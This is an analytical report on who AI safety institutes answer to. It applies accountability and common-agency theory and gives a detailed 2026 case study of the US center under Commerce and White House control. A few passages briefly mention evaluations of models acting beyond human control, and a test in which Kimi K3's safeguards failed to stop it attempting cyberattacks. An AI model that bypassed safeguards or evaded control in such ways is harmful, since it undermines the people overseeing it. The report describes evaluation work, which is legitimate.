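# Who AI safety institutes answer to: reporting lines and accountability in national and regional institutes

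## What AI safety institutes do and what it means to answer for one

An AI safety institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models and advises a government on their risks. These models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The institutes usually have no power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Other governments have since set up similar bodies, and some institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names.

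Many of these institutes have more than one superior. One may answer to a ministry and to the office of the president or prime minister, another to several ministries, and another to the ministry that pays for it (its sponsor) and the research organisation that employs its staff (its host). A few bodies serve a group of states. Having several superiors may bring in money and expertise, and may do no harm while they agree. But if they disagree or something goes wrong, it can be hard to find anyone who has to explain what happened.

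### The work and its limits

The first institutes grew out of a quick series of decisions by the British government. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced models. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and had turned it into the AI Safety Institute by November, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes as of autumn 2024. All three were part of government, relied on technical expertise and had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general. The British institute had about £100 million, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

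Evaluations were the core of the work. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves in areas where it might cause serious harm. By May 2024 the British evaluators had checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round the models' safeguards. Araujo and colleagues grouped the rest of the work into research on how to make models safer, standards for industry and government, and cooperation with companies and foreign counterparts. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, while the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on tests from abroad. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis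 and colleagues, 2024) summarised an Oxford workshop whose participants also saw a role for institutes in coordinating outside organisations, and discussed how institutes should handle classified material.

None of the three could compel a company to do anything. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that it and the companies would share information voluntarily. Its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in this, since a small technical body without hard powers avoids much of the procedure and political conflict that regulation brings. It still has some leverage, because a company that refuses access may expect the government to use stronger powers. The European Union's AI Office,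 which dates from the same period, is the main exception because it enforces a law and evaluates models as part of that job.

If that account of leverage is right, an institute's influence depends on who backs it, so who it answers to matters to companies as well as to the civil service. Its superiors are not always easy to identify. Araujo and colleagues place the Japanese institute under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation in one passage and in an agency of the economy ministry in another. The discrepancy is probably less a mistake than a reflection of how several parts of government steer the institute.

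An institute with no say over releases still has decisions to answer for. Its staff choose which models to test and for which dangers, and somebody decides who hears the results and when. Missing a danger or warning about it too late can do damage even if the institute has no formal power. The UK government also promised "publicly accountable evaluations", so it is fair to ask what that would require.

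### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which concerns the European Union, proposes a narrow meaning for accountability, a word people often use for almost any virtue in government. It requires an actor who gives an account and a forum that receives it. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. For an AI safety institute, the actor is the institute or its head, and the forum may be a minister, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a court.

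Scholars disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens included them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information with no commitment. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. An audit office can rarely punish anyone, but it can expose waste to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

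The definition excludes transparency and consultation, which often pass for accountability. An institute that puts its test reports online is transparent, which helps, but no particular person has to read them and ask why a test was so weak. Asking academics and companies to comment on next year's research agenda is consultation, because they give their views beforehand but don't judge the work afterwards. Accountability is harder to distinguish from control. Bovens treated it as one form of control among others, since a superior can also steer conduct in advance through orders, money and rules. A minister who tells an institute to test a certain model is controlling it, and accountability begins when the institute's head has to explain to the minister how the test went.

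A forum also need not be a superior. A court can judge an institute's conduct without having given it a task. Bovens counted at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own idea of good conduct, and called the resulting difficulty the problem of many eyes. An institute with one superior would therefore still have several forums to satisfy, and adding a second superior would give it another source of orders.

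### Five powers over an institute

In a parliamentary system, political accountability runs back along a chain of delegation. Voters give authority to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials; officials then account to their minister, and the minister to parliament. The chain is easy to follow when one minister holds all the powers over a body. With AI safety institutes those powers often lie in different hands, and five questions show where:

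1. Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who sets the budget?
3. Who gives the institute its instructions, including what to test?
4. Who approves the publication of results?
5. Who answers for the institute to the legislature?

Each of the five questions can have a different answer. For example, a president's office might choose an institute's head, its money might come through a ministry, and a security agency might decide what it can publish. The first three powers are mainly means of control in Bovens's sense, although dismissal and budget cuts can also be consequences of a bad account. Control over publication is different because it determines what every other forum can know, and a parliamentary committee cannot ask about a test it has never heard of.

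The fifth power, answering for the institute to the legislature, is the only one that is itself a form of accountability, and it means little without the others. A minister who neither chose the head nor gave the orders can explain the institute's decisions to parliament, but parliament would then be rebuking someone who could not have acted differently. An institute has a single accountable principal when one named superior appoints its head, funds it, directs it and answers for it to the legislature. It has dual reporting when it or its head answers to two superiors. A ministry whose opinion the head must hear but may disregard holds none of the five powers, however often its officials attend meetings.

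### Several superiors, separately or together

In the theory of delegation, a "principal" hands a task to an agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, the 2006 introduction to a book on international organisations, set a strict test under which a principal must be able both to grant authority and to take it back. By this test, the US Congress is the president's principal when it authorises the president to write environmental rules on its behalf and can later withdraw the permission, but not merely because it can remove the president by impeachment. Some economists use the word for anyone who can affect an agent's incentives. By that broader definition, AI companies would be principals of the institutes that test them, since they can withhold their models. The strict test seems better here because a company may have a great deal of influence over an institute, but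 it did not give the institute its task and cannot revoke it.

Even an unwritten arrangement can meet the strict test, since Hawkins and colleagues allow for informal or implicit contracts. An adviser in a prime minister's office who in practice assigns work to an institute and takes it away again could therefore qualify, even if no statute mentions the post. They also warn against inferring independence from a mandate. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little real autonomy.

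When an agent has several principals, it matters whether they have to agree before instructing it. The usual reference for the distinction between multiple and collective principals is *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006), a chapter on development aid in the same book. Multiple principals each instruct or reward the agent separately, while a collective principal consists of several members who must first settle on one instruction, for example by a council vote.

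Suppose a small country's digital and security ministries each pay some of the staff at its institute. The digital minister asks the head of the institute to publish all test results within a month, and the security minister asks for nothing to be published. The institute has multiple principals, and the head has to choose which minister to disappoint. Now suppose that the two ministers sit on a board, and only the board can instruct the head. The ministers have become a collective principal, so the head receives one instruction, or none if they cannot agree. They now have to settle the disagreement themselves instead of leaving it to the head, which delays the decision.

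Research on the World Bank illustrates why it matters whom an institution answers to. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) summarises two approaches. Some researchers treat the United States as the Bank's one important principal and argue that America's friends get loans with fewer and milder conditions. Others treat the member states as a collective principal and focus on coalitions, which gain influence through the Bank's voting rules. An observer with the wrong model would look for the source of a decision in the wrong place, and a legislator asking why an AI safety institute stayed silent could make the same mistake.

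### When nobody answers

Suppose staff at the invented institute find that a new model gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. The ministers disagree about publication, the findings go unpublished for four months, the company releases the model and somebody misuses it. Parliament asks for an explanation and hears that the digital minister wanted to publish, the security minister had only raised a concern about secrecy, the head was waiting for a clear instruction, and the institute never had responsibility for release decisions. Each of these statements may be true. The result is a responsibility gap, meaning a decision or failure that no person or body has to answer for, although several took part.

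So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. The two customary responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everybody. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking instead whether each official's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and whether that official could have done otherwise.

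Applied carefully, these tests cover more cases than one might expect. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because it would clear every official in turn and leave nobody responsible. Thompson also recommended describing the outcome narrowly. In the invented case, no official caused the misuse of the model in any simple sense, but particular people left a finished test unreported for four months, and a committee can ask them why.

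Even so, an organisation may do more harm than its members can fairly be blamed for. Thompson therefore proposed naming particular people after a failure to oversee the organisation's structure and correct it or recommend corrections, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. Thompson admitted the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined duties. This complicates the case for a single accountable principal, because a lone minister may "take responsibility" and suffer nothing, while two superiors with exact and separate duties might leave no gap in responsibility.

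Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers. In a responsibility void, none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome. In fragmented responsibility, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The invented case looks like fragmentation, because each minister and the head are responsible for part of the delay. There can still be a gap in the institutional sense if parliament can question only one of them or if each can answer only for a fragment. Philosophers of technology also use "responsibility gap" for the question of who is to blame when a machine does something that neither its makers nor its users could foresee. The gaps discussed here are between officials and would exist even if the institute did not work on AI.

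An institute can also have the opposite problem of answering to everyone. *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) distinguishes five things that people may want when they demand accountability: transparency, liability to penalties, obedience to a controlling authority, respect for rules, and responsiveness to the public's wishes. Conflicting expectations of this kind make an organisation less effective, a condition Koppell called "multiple accountabilities disorder". The paper's example is ICANN, the body that administers the internet's domain name system, whose leaders faced heavy criticism and incompatible demands in its first four years. Bovens objected that such a broad list makes it very hard to establish whether an organisation is accountable at all. That seems right as a point about definitions, but the demands can still clash. A single case cannot show how common the disorder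 is, but ICANN was, like the institutes, a young technical body with a public task.

An AI safety institute could easily face conflicting demands. The legislature wants openness, the security ministry wants secrecy, and a company that lent its model voluntarily expects discretion. A head who tries to partly satisfy all three may publish a summary that is too vague for parliament to question and still too candid for the company, which then hesitates to lend its next model.

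## What theory predicts when one body has several superiors

Economists call it common agency when one agent has several principals. Much of the formal case for a single superior comes from models of common agency. The case for several superiors, which is older and simpler, is that one overseer may catch what another has missed. Both cases depend on assumptions that are easier to see with small numbers.

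### Rewards that pull against each other

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies principals who act at the same time and without coordinating. The arrangement can be voluntary, as when several manufacturers use the same sales agent. It is "intrinsic" when someone already holds the right to make a decision and others try to influence it. Those others count as principals in the broad sense of the term that some economists prefer. An AI safety institute is closer to the intrinsic case, because its head cannot accept one ministry as a superior and decline another. Together, the principals pay no more than they must for whatever the agent does, but the agent usually does the wrong thing unless the principals could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost by colluding. Having separate superiors therefore causes harm in cases where even united superiors would have had difficulty,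 for instance because nobody can observe effort.

The economist Avinash Dixit applied the idea to government in a 1996 book, *The Making of Economic Policy*, to explain why public bodies rarely tie rewards closely to results. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, sets out a simple version of the model. An agent works on several tasks, and each task produces a result that matters to one principal. The principals see only the results, which depend on both effort and luck. Each principal can reward or penalize the agent for any result, including those that matter only to the others. The agent dislikes both effort and risk.

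The strength of an incentive, s, is the share of a result's value that the agent receives for producing it. The variable a is the agent's risk aversion multiplied by the noise in the results and by the rate at which extra effort becomes costly. A single principal who values a unit of the result at 1 raises s until 1 = s + as. The first term on the right is the compensation for the agent's extra effort, and the second is the compensation for bearing more risk. Solving for s gives s = 1/(1 + a).

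Now suppose n principals choose separately. Let S be the total incentive on one result, and s each principal's own part of it. Each principal pays for only part of the extra effort, because the others' rewards cover the rest. But each has to compensate the agent for all of the extra risk, since it takes the others' payments as fixed. The principal who wants the result therefore sets 1 = s + aS, and each of the others, who gain nothing from it, sets 0 = s + aS. Adding up these n conditions gives 1 = S + naS, so S = 1/(1 + na). The uncoordinated principals therefore set the same total incentive as a lone principal would if the agent were n times as risk-averse.

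With a = 1, the numbers are:

| Number of principals | Incentive from the principal who wants the result | Incentive from each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Effort is proportional to the total, so three principals get half as much effort as one would. The loss depends heavily on a. If a is only 0.1, the totals for one, two and three principals are 0.91, 0.83 and 0.77. The total stays the same if the principals divide the value of the result among themselves, so the loss does not depend on their having different aims.

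The negative numbers mean that each principal penalises success on tasks that benefit someone else, because an agent who works less hard on those tasks will accept a lower fixed salary. At an institute, for example, a security ministry might mark the head down for spending weeks on public reports. The effect is worse when the tasks compete for the same effort. If each principal could reward only its own result, the total would return to 0.50 however many principals there were, but *Incentives for Effort* casts doubt on whether information and rewards can be separated so neatly in politics.

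The theory applies only partly to a civil-service institute that pays no bonuses. Rewards need not be money, since a ministry can offer promotion, computing time, access to secret material or public praise, and it can also embarrass people. Other assumptions seem reasonable too. Superiors can't easily see effort, and a test that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the test was weak. Staff who chose secure careers may well dislike risk. But the assumption about salaries fits badly. Pay scales fix civil-service salaries, so a ministry saves little by discouraging work for its rival, which weakens the main reason for the negative rewards. Nor does anyone reward evaluators in exact proportion to a measured result. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) questioned the more basic premise that riskier work carries weaker incentives. The figures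 in the table are best read as showing only the direction of the effect, and even that is uncertain where superiors have few rewards to give.

A similar result can arise without risk aversion. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled an agency that knows how hard its project is while its overseers do not. The more an overseer rewards effort on hard projects, the more tempted the agency is to pass off an easy project as a hard one, so the overseer asks for less effort than would otherwise be best. With two overseers, each makes this reduction, so the total reduction doubles. Suppose that the ideal effort is 1, difficulty is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and the burden of effort on the agency is half the effort squared. On a project of difficulty 0.2, one overseer gets an effort of 0.8 and two get 0.6. Martimort, Semenov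 and Stole (2018), in *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game*, analysed this class of model more generally, and the distortion can again grow with the number of overseers.

In Gailmard's model, the loss disappears if both overseers learn how hard the project is. *Common Agency and Coordination* (1997) reaches a related conclusion about government policy, that several principals with complete information can still arrive at an efficient outcome. Suppose the invented institute's digital minister values full publication of a test at 10, a summary at 7 and silence at 0, while its security minister values them at 0, 6 and 8. If each minister rewards the institute's head in line with these values, the head earns the most from the summary (13, against 10 for full publication and 8 for silence), which is also the best option for the ministers jointly.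 The harm from having several superiors should therefore be greatest where they understand the work least. That is a worry for AI evaluations, which few ministers or senior officials could assess for themselves.

### Leaving the checks to someone else

Superiors can learn more by checking, but checking takes time and money. Suppose a proper audit of an institute's tests would cost 8 and be worth 6 to each of two ministries. Together they would gain 12, so the audit is worth doing. But neither ministry will pay 8 to gain 6, so nobody does it. A single superior who received the whole benefit would order the audit.

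Gailmard's overseers, who are legislators, face this problem even though they all want the agency to do well. If an audit is fully reliable, the problem arises when it costs more than either overseer would gain alone but less than they would gain together. In the example, if the audit cost 5, one ministry would pay for it and the other would benefit for free. If it cost 13, it would not be worth doing. Private benefits can also solve the problem. A minister who expected favourable headlines worth 3 would value the audit at 9 and pay for it.

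In the model, better audits and overseers who care more about oversight both widen the range of costs at which overseers do too little. A better audit is worth more to the overseer who conducts it, but also to everyone else, and that overseer ignores their gain. Repeated dealings between the overseers could help, as could a leader with the authority to assign the work.

Gailmard's argument assumes that whatever one overseer learns, the others learn too. This is plausible for public hearings in Congress, but much less so for an institute that handles classified material. If a security ministry keeps its audit to itself, the digital ministry cannot free-ride on it and has a stronger reason to do its own. Secrecy might then lead to more checking and more duplicated work.

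### When superiors disagree

The arguments so far do not require the superiors to disagree. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996), by Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott, deals with disagreement by modelling American agencies under several political institutions at once. Hammond and Knott represent policies as points in a space and work out which ones the superiors could agree to overturn.

At the invented institute, the two ministers disagree about how long to wait before publishing a test. The digital minister would like 30 days and the security minister 180, and each prefers a delay closer to their own ideal. The head sets the delay, and only the two ministers together can overrule it. If the head chooses 90 days, the digital minister wants a shorter delay and the security minister a longer one, so they cannot agree on a change. The same holds for any delay from 30 to 180 days, so the head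 can choose freely within a 150-day range. If the head chose 200 days, both ministers would agree to shorten the delay. If the ministers' ideals were 60 and 90 days, the range would be only 30 days, and with only one minister there would be no range.

In this example, the head's freedom depends less on the number of superiors than on how far apart their preferences are. A third minister who wanted 100 days would leave that freedom unchanged, while one who wanted 240 would widen the range to 210 days.

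Suppose instead that the head needs both ministers' consent to depart from an existing 120-day rule. The institute finds something dangerous, and the head wants to publish within 40 days. The digital minister agrees but the security minister refuses, so the institute has to wait. The ministers want the same things as before, but their disagreement now blocks the head, whereas it left the head free to act when both had to agree to stop the institute. Where nobody has written down which rule applies, a cautious head may behave as if consent were necessary.

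A head can also exploit having several superiors. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that American intelligence agencies "forum shop" among their many overseers, taking a matter to whichever is most likely to give the answer they want. Gibson adds that overseers tend to neglect their duties when there are too many of them, so the agencies end up deciding policy. An institute might also forum shop over a risky test, presenting it as research to one ministry and as security work to another.

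Some of this freedom may be useful. A single minister who was eager to attract AI companies could discourage tests that might produce alarming results. A second minister with the opposite bias might give the evaluators more room to follow the evidence, but only if the two biases roughly offset each other and the institute's head uses the freedom well.

### A second pair of eyes

A single superior can also overlook things. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government, which reformers tend to treat as waste, can protect against the failure of any one part. Suppose each overseer misses 30% of an institute's serious failures, such as a test that failed to detect a dangerous capability. Two independent overseers would both miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3), and three would all miss 2.7%.

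These figures assume that either overseer can act on a problem alone. If both must agree to act, a failure gets through whenever at least one of them misses it, which is 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 30% for a single overseer. Two ministers on a board that needs unanimity are in this position, so a collective principal that spares the head from conflicting orders may be slower to recognise trouble. But letting either minister act alone produces more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10% of sound decisions, 19% of them will be held up when one objection is enough, compared with 1% when both ministers must object.

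A second overseer also helps more when its errors are less correlated with the first's. If each misses 30% of failures, the chance that both miss a given failure is 0.09 + 0.21r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 19.5% of failures, and at 1 they both miss 30%, so the second overseer adds nothing. Two ministries that read the same report from the institute will miss most of what the report misses. A second superior with its own technical staff, or its own source of information inside the companies, would add more than one that relies on the same report.

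Even overseers with separate sources may rely on each other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier work had taken the behaviour of duplicate agencies as given. Ting modelled one principal who assigns a task to one or more agents, who choose how hard to work and may have aims of their own. Several agents can do worse than one if each leaves the effort to the others. The argument applies to ministries if parliament is the principal and the ministries are its agents for checking the institute. Two ministries do worse than one attentive ministry if each relaxes until it misses more than about 55% of failures. If each misses 60%, for example, the two together miss 36%.

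Better checks can make two ministries less likely to find out the truth about an institute, as a numerical version of Gailmard's model shows. Suppose that finding out is worth 10 to each ministry and that a check costs 2. If a check succeeds 70% of the time, a second one raises the chance of finding out by 21 percentage points. That is worth 2.1 to the ministry that runs it, so both ministries check and miss the truth only 9% of the time. If the success rate rises to 75%, the second check adds 18.75 points, which is worth slightly less than 2, so one ministry stops checking. The chance of missing the truth then rises from 9% to 25%, and the ministries' joint gain after costs falls from 14.2 to 13.

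Overlap between bodies is also weak evidence that anyone designed them for reliability. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* connects duplication in American government to how Congress divides its work among committees. Overlap that arose this way may still catch errors, but nobody has necessarily arranged for the overseers to have separate information.

### Telling the explanations apart

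*Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin 2013), which draws on a survey of American federal executives, attributes slow progress in research on who influences agencies partly to competing theoretical predictions and partly to the difficulty of measuring influence. Weak work at an institute with two superiors would be consistent with several of the mechanisms above, so a better test looks for something that fewer of them predict.

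| Mechanism | If the superiors want the same thing | If another superior joins | What an observer might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting rewards | Incentives still weaken | Incentives weaken further | Staff lose standing with one superior for work that helps another |
| Free-riding | Superiors may still check too little | Each has more reason to leave checks to the others | Superiors cite one another's reviews instead of doing their own |
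| Disagreement | Little or no effect | An effect only if the newcomer's views lie outside the existing range | Freedom or delay increases as views diverge |
| Redundancy | Fewer failures go unnoticed | A further but smaller improvement | One superior catches failures that another missed |

Counting superiors would therefore be a poor test on its own. Researchers would also need to know how much the superiors' views differ, whether each can act alone, and where each gets its information.

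A change in what superiors share would be especially useful for telling these explanations apart. Suppose two ministries start sharing everything they learn about an institute. If the main problem was free-riding, they should carry out fewer reviews between them. If the problem was that neither understood how hard the work was, and sharing information fixes this, the institute's staff should work harder or waste less. If redundancy had been protecting the public, the number of reviews might stay the same while both ministries miss more failures, because they now rely on the same information. If the problem was disagreement, publication delays should change only if the new information changes what the ministries want.

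## The United States: a center shared between the Commerce Department and the White House

The Commerce Department set up the American institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US center is still formally part of NIST, but during 2026 White House officials reportedly forced out a director, stopped some of the center's publications and asked its staff to report to them. Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously and whose accounts often favored their own side.

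### One chain of command until 2026

On paper, the center's head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. Congress funds the center and can ask the Secretary how it uses the money. Commerce therefore held four of the five powers (appointment, instruction, publication and answering to the legislature), and Congress held the fifth, the budget. An American agency is unlikely to get much closer to having a single accountable principal.

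Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used these powers in June 2025 to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department promised a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" center in the full title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick also complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). A year later, national security became the main argument for tighter control of the center.

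The White House already influenced the center's work through general policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it directed the center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Presidents often set policy this way and leave a department to carry it out, and the Secretary can still answer for the details.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the center under the name adopted in autumn 2026, lists its duties as voluntary agreements with AI developers, assessments of foreign systems and help with voluntary standards. It also gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Classified testing was always likely to involve other agencies, so the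 center was unlikely to be the government's only evaluator.

The center has little money for its work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million, because the center also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By Transformer's count, the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

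### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he held the post for four days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Accounts differ on who reversed the appointment. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and that it picked the scientist Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post was right, at least some people in the White House learned only after the appointment whom Commerce had chosen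 or where he had worked. The White House could apparently overrule Commerce's choice of director even after the appointment.

Around the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to manage the center with him: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advised the president on cybersecurity and coordinated the government's work on it. The invitation became public only in October, when a Reuters report on CNA relayed what a senior Commerce official had told the news website The Information. The official dated the invitation to six months earlier. It could have come after the trouble over Burns, in which case Lutnick may have wanted to avoid another surprise, or before it, in which case joint management failed at its first serious decision.

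Nobody has described how the three co-managers were supposed to resolve disagreements. Without a voting rule, they were closer to multiple principals than to a collective one, and the center's head had to work out whose instructions to follow.

An early sign of confusion came in May, when an announcement about testing models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from the Commerce website. Transformer reported that the department had removed it without explanation. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, White House officials had told the center to take it down. Both accounts can be true, but readers of the website could not have known that the decision came from outside the department.

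### The NSA director and the "covered frontier model"

Anthropic's Mythos model, which could carry out cyberattacks, alarmed the administration that spring. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cyber risks of advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name the center.

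In Section 3 of the order, Trump gave three departments 60 days to build a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The three were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. On all of this, they had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who would act through the director of NIST.

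A separate sentence assigns the determination itself to the NSA director, who makes it after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives "as appropriate". Commerce is not on this list, so it has a right to be heard on how the process should work but no guaranteed part in deciding about a particular model. Even the right to be heard was a late addition. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the Commerce Secretary was missing from that part of the draft in May.

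The key sentence is also unclear. It follows an instruction to "determine the threshold" and begins with "Such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that the NSA director makes the final determination, and noted that the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as making the NSA director responsible for both setting and applying the threshold, and objects that nobody outside would then be able to catch errors. Senator Ted Budd, writing later in June, thought that the three agencies would set the threshold and that the NSA director would decide when to share assessments with developers.

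The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, also found the roles and resources for building the tests unclear. Lawyers, researchers and a senator could not agree on who decides what, so it was probably unclear to officials at the center too.

There were reasonable grounds for involving the NSA. It has far more expertise in cyberattacks than the center, and publishing detailed tests of an AI system's attack skills could help criminals. Two evaluators might also have been better than one if each had tested models in its own way and been free to warn of dangers. But according to the Hindustan Times reprint, some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing. Others saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to play a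 larger role.

### What stopped in June

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The center continued to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not explain who had authority over the center's publications.

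The halt was incomplete or did not last. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the report of the halt. On July 23, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint assessment with the British institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop cyberattacks during the tests.

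The center also continued to issue technical guidance. NIST's list of recent updates includes a request for comments, due by February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring how much AI systems help people carry out difficult tasks. It also includes practices for responding to incidents while companies train and test AI. Both items use the center's newest name, so they date from autumn 2026 at the earliest.

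The claim in AP's November report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center "has stopped publishing its research" therefore seems too broad. The reported order was about assessments of individual models. The assessments known to have appeared since then covered Chinese models with publicly downloadable weights, and testing these raises fewer problems of commercial secrecy than testing an unreleased American model. Representative Ro Khanna complained more narrowly that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on censorship and propaganda.

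The Kimi K3 assessment may have come out because officials lifted the order, made an exception for Chinese models or decided that the order did not cover joint work. British participation may also have mattered, because the White House could not stop the UK institute from publishing its own results. Nobody has said publicly who approved the release.

The scope of the halt is also odd, because officials reportedly justified it by the need to implement an order about cyber capabilities, but the center also tests whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons. If the halt covered those assessments, it held back information that the new classified process was not designed to produce. The order gave agencies until August 1 to build that process, yet AP was still describing a halt in November.

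### One decision and two letters

Fall resigned on July 20, about three months after taking over. According to Axios, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST director Arvind Raman, who had taken office on June 30, also became the center's acting head. Because the center's head reports directly to the NIST director, this removed one level of supervision within Commerce. More than three months later, AP reported that the center still had no permanent director.

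Two members of Congress wrote to different people about the halt that summer. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise and asked the two directors to let the center continue its work and "to the extent possible" publish it (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Lutnick received only a copy, as did the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff, the NSA director and Bessent. The heads of the center and NIST were not among the recipients.

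Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. The letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) begins from the fact that Commerce supervises the center. Khanna asked for answers to four questions by September 1. One was about the "specific justifications" for three reported actions: the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the testing agreements and the halt to publication.

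Khanna's letter comes much closer than Budd's request to accountability as Bovens defined it. Budd asked for a different decision in future but did not ask anyone to justify the existing one, while Khanna asked for reasons and set a deadline. But Khanna asked Lutnick, even though he attributed the two removals to the White House and the Journal report he cited attributed the halt to White House officials. Lutnick could have truthfully replied that others gave the order, and Cairncross could have truthfully told Budd that the center belonged to Commerce.

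It is unclear whether anyone answered either letter. AP reported in November that Congress had begun asking about the halt in August, but did not mention a reply. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the center. A private reply would have informed the two legislators but not other committees or the public.

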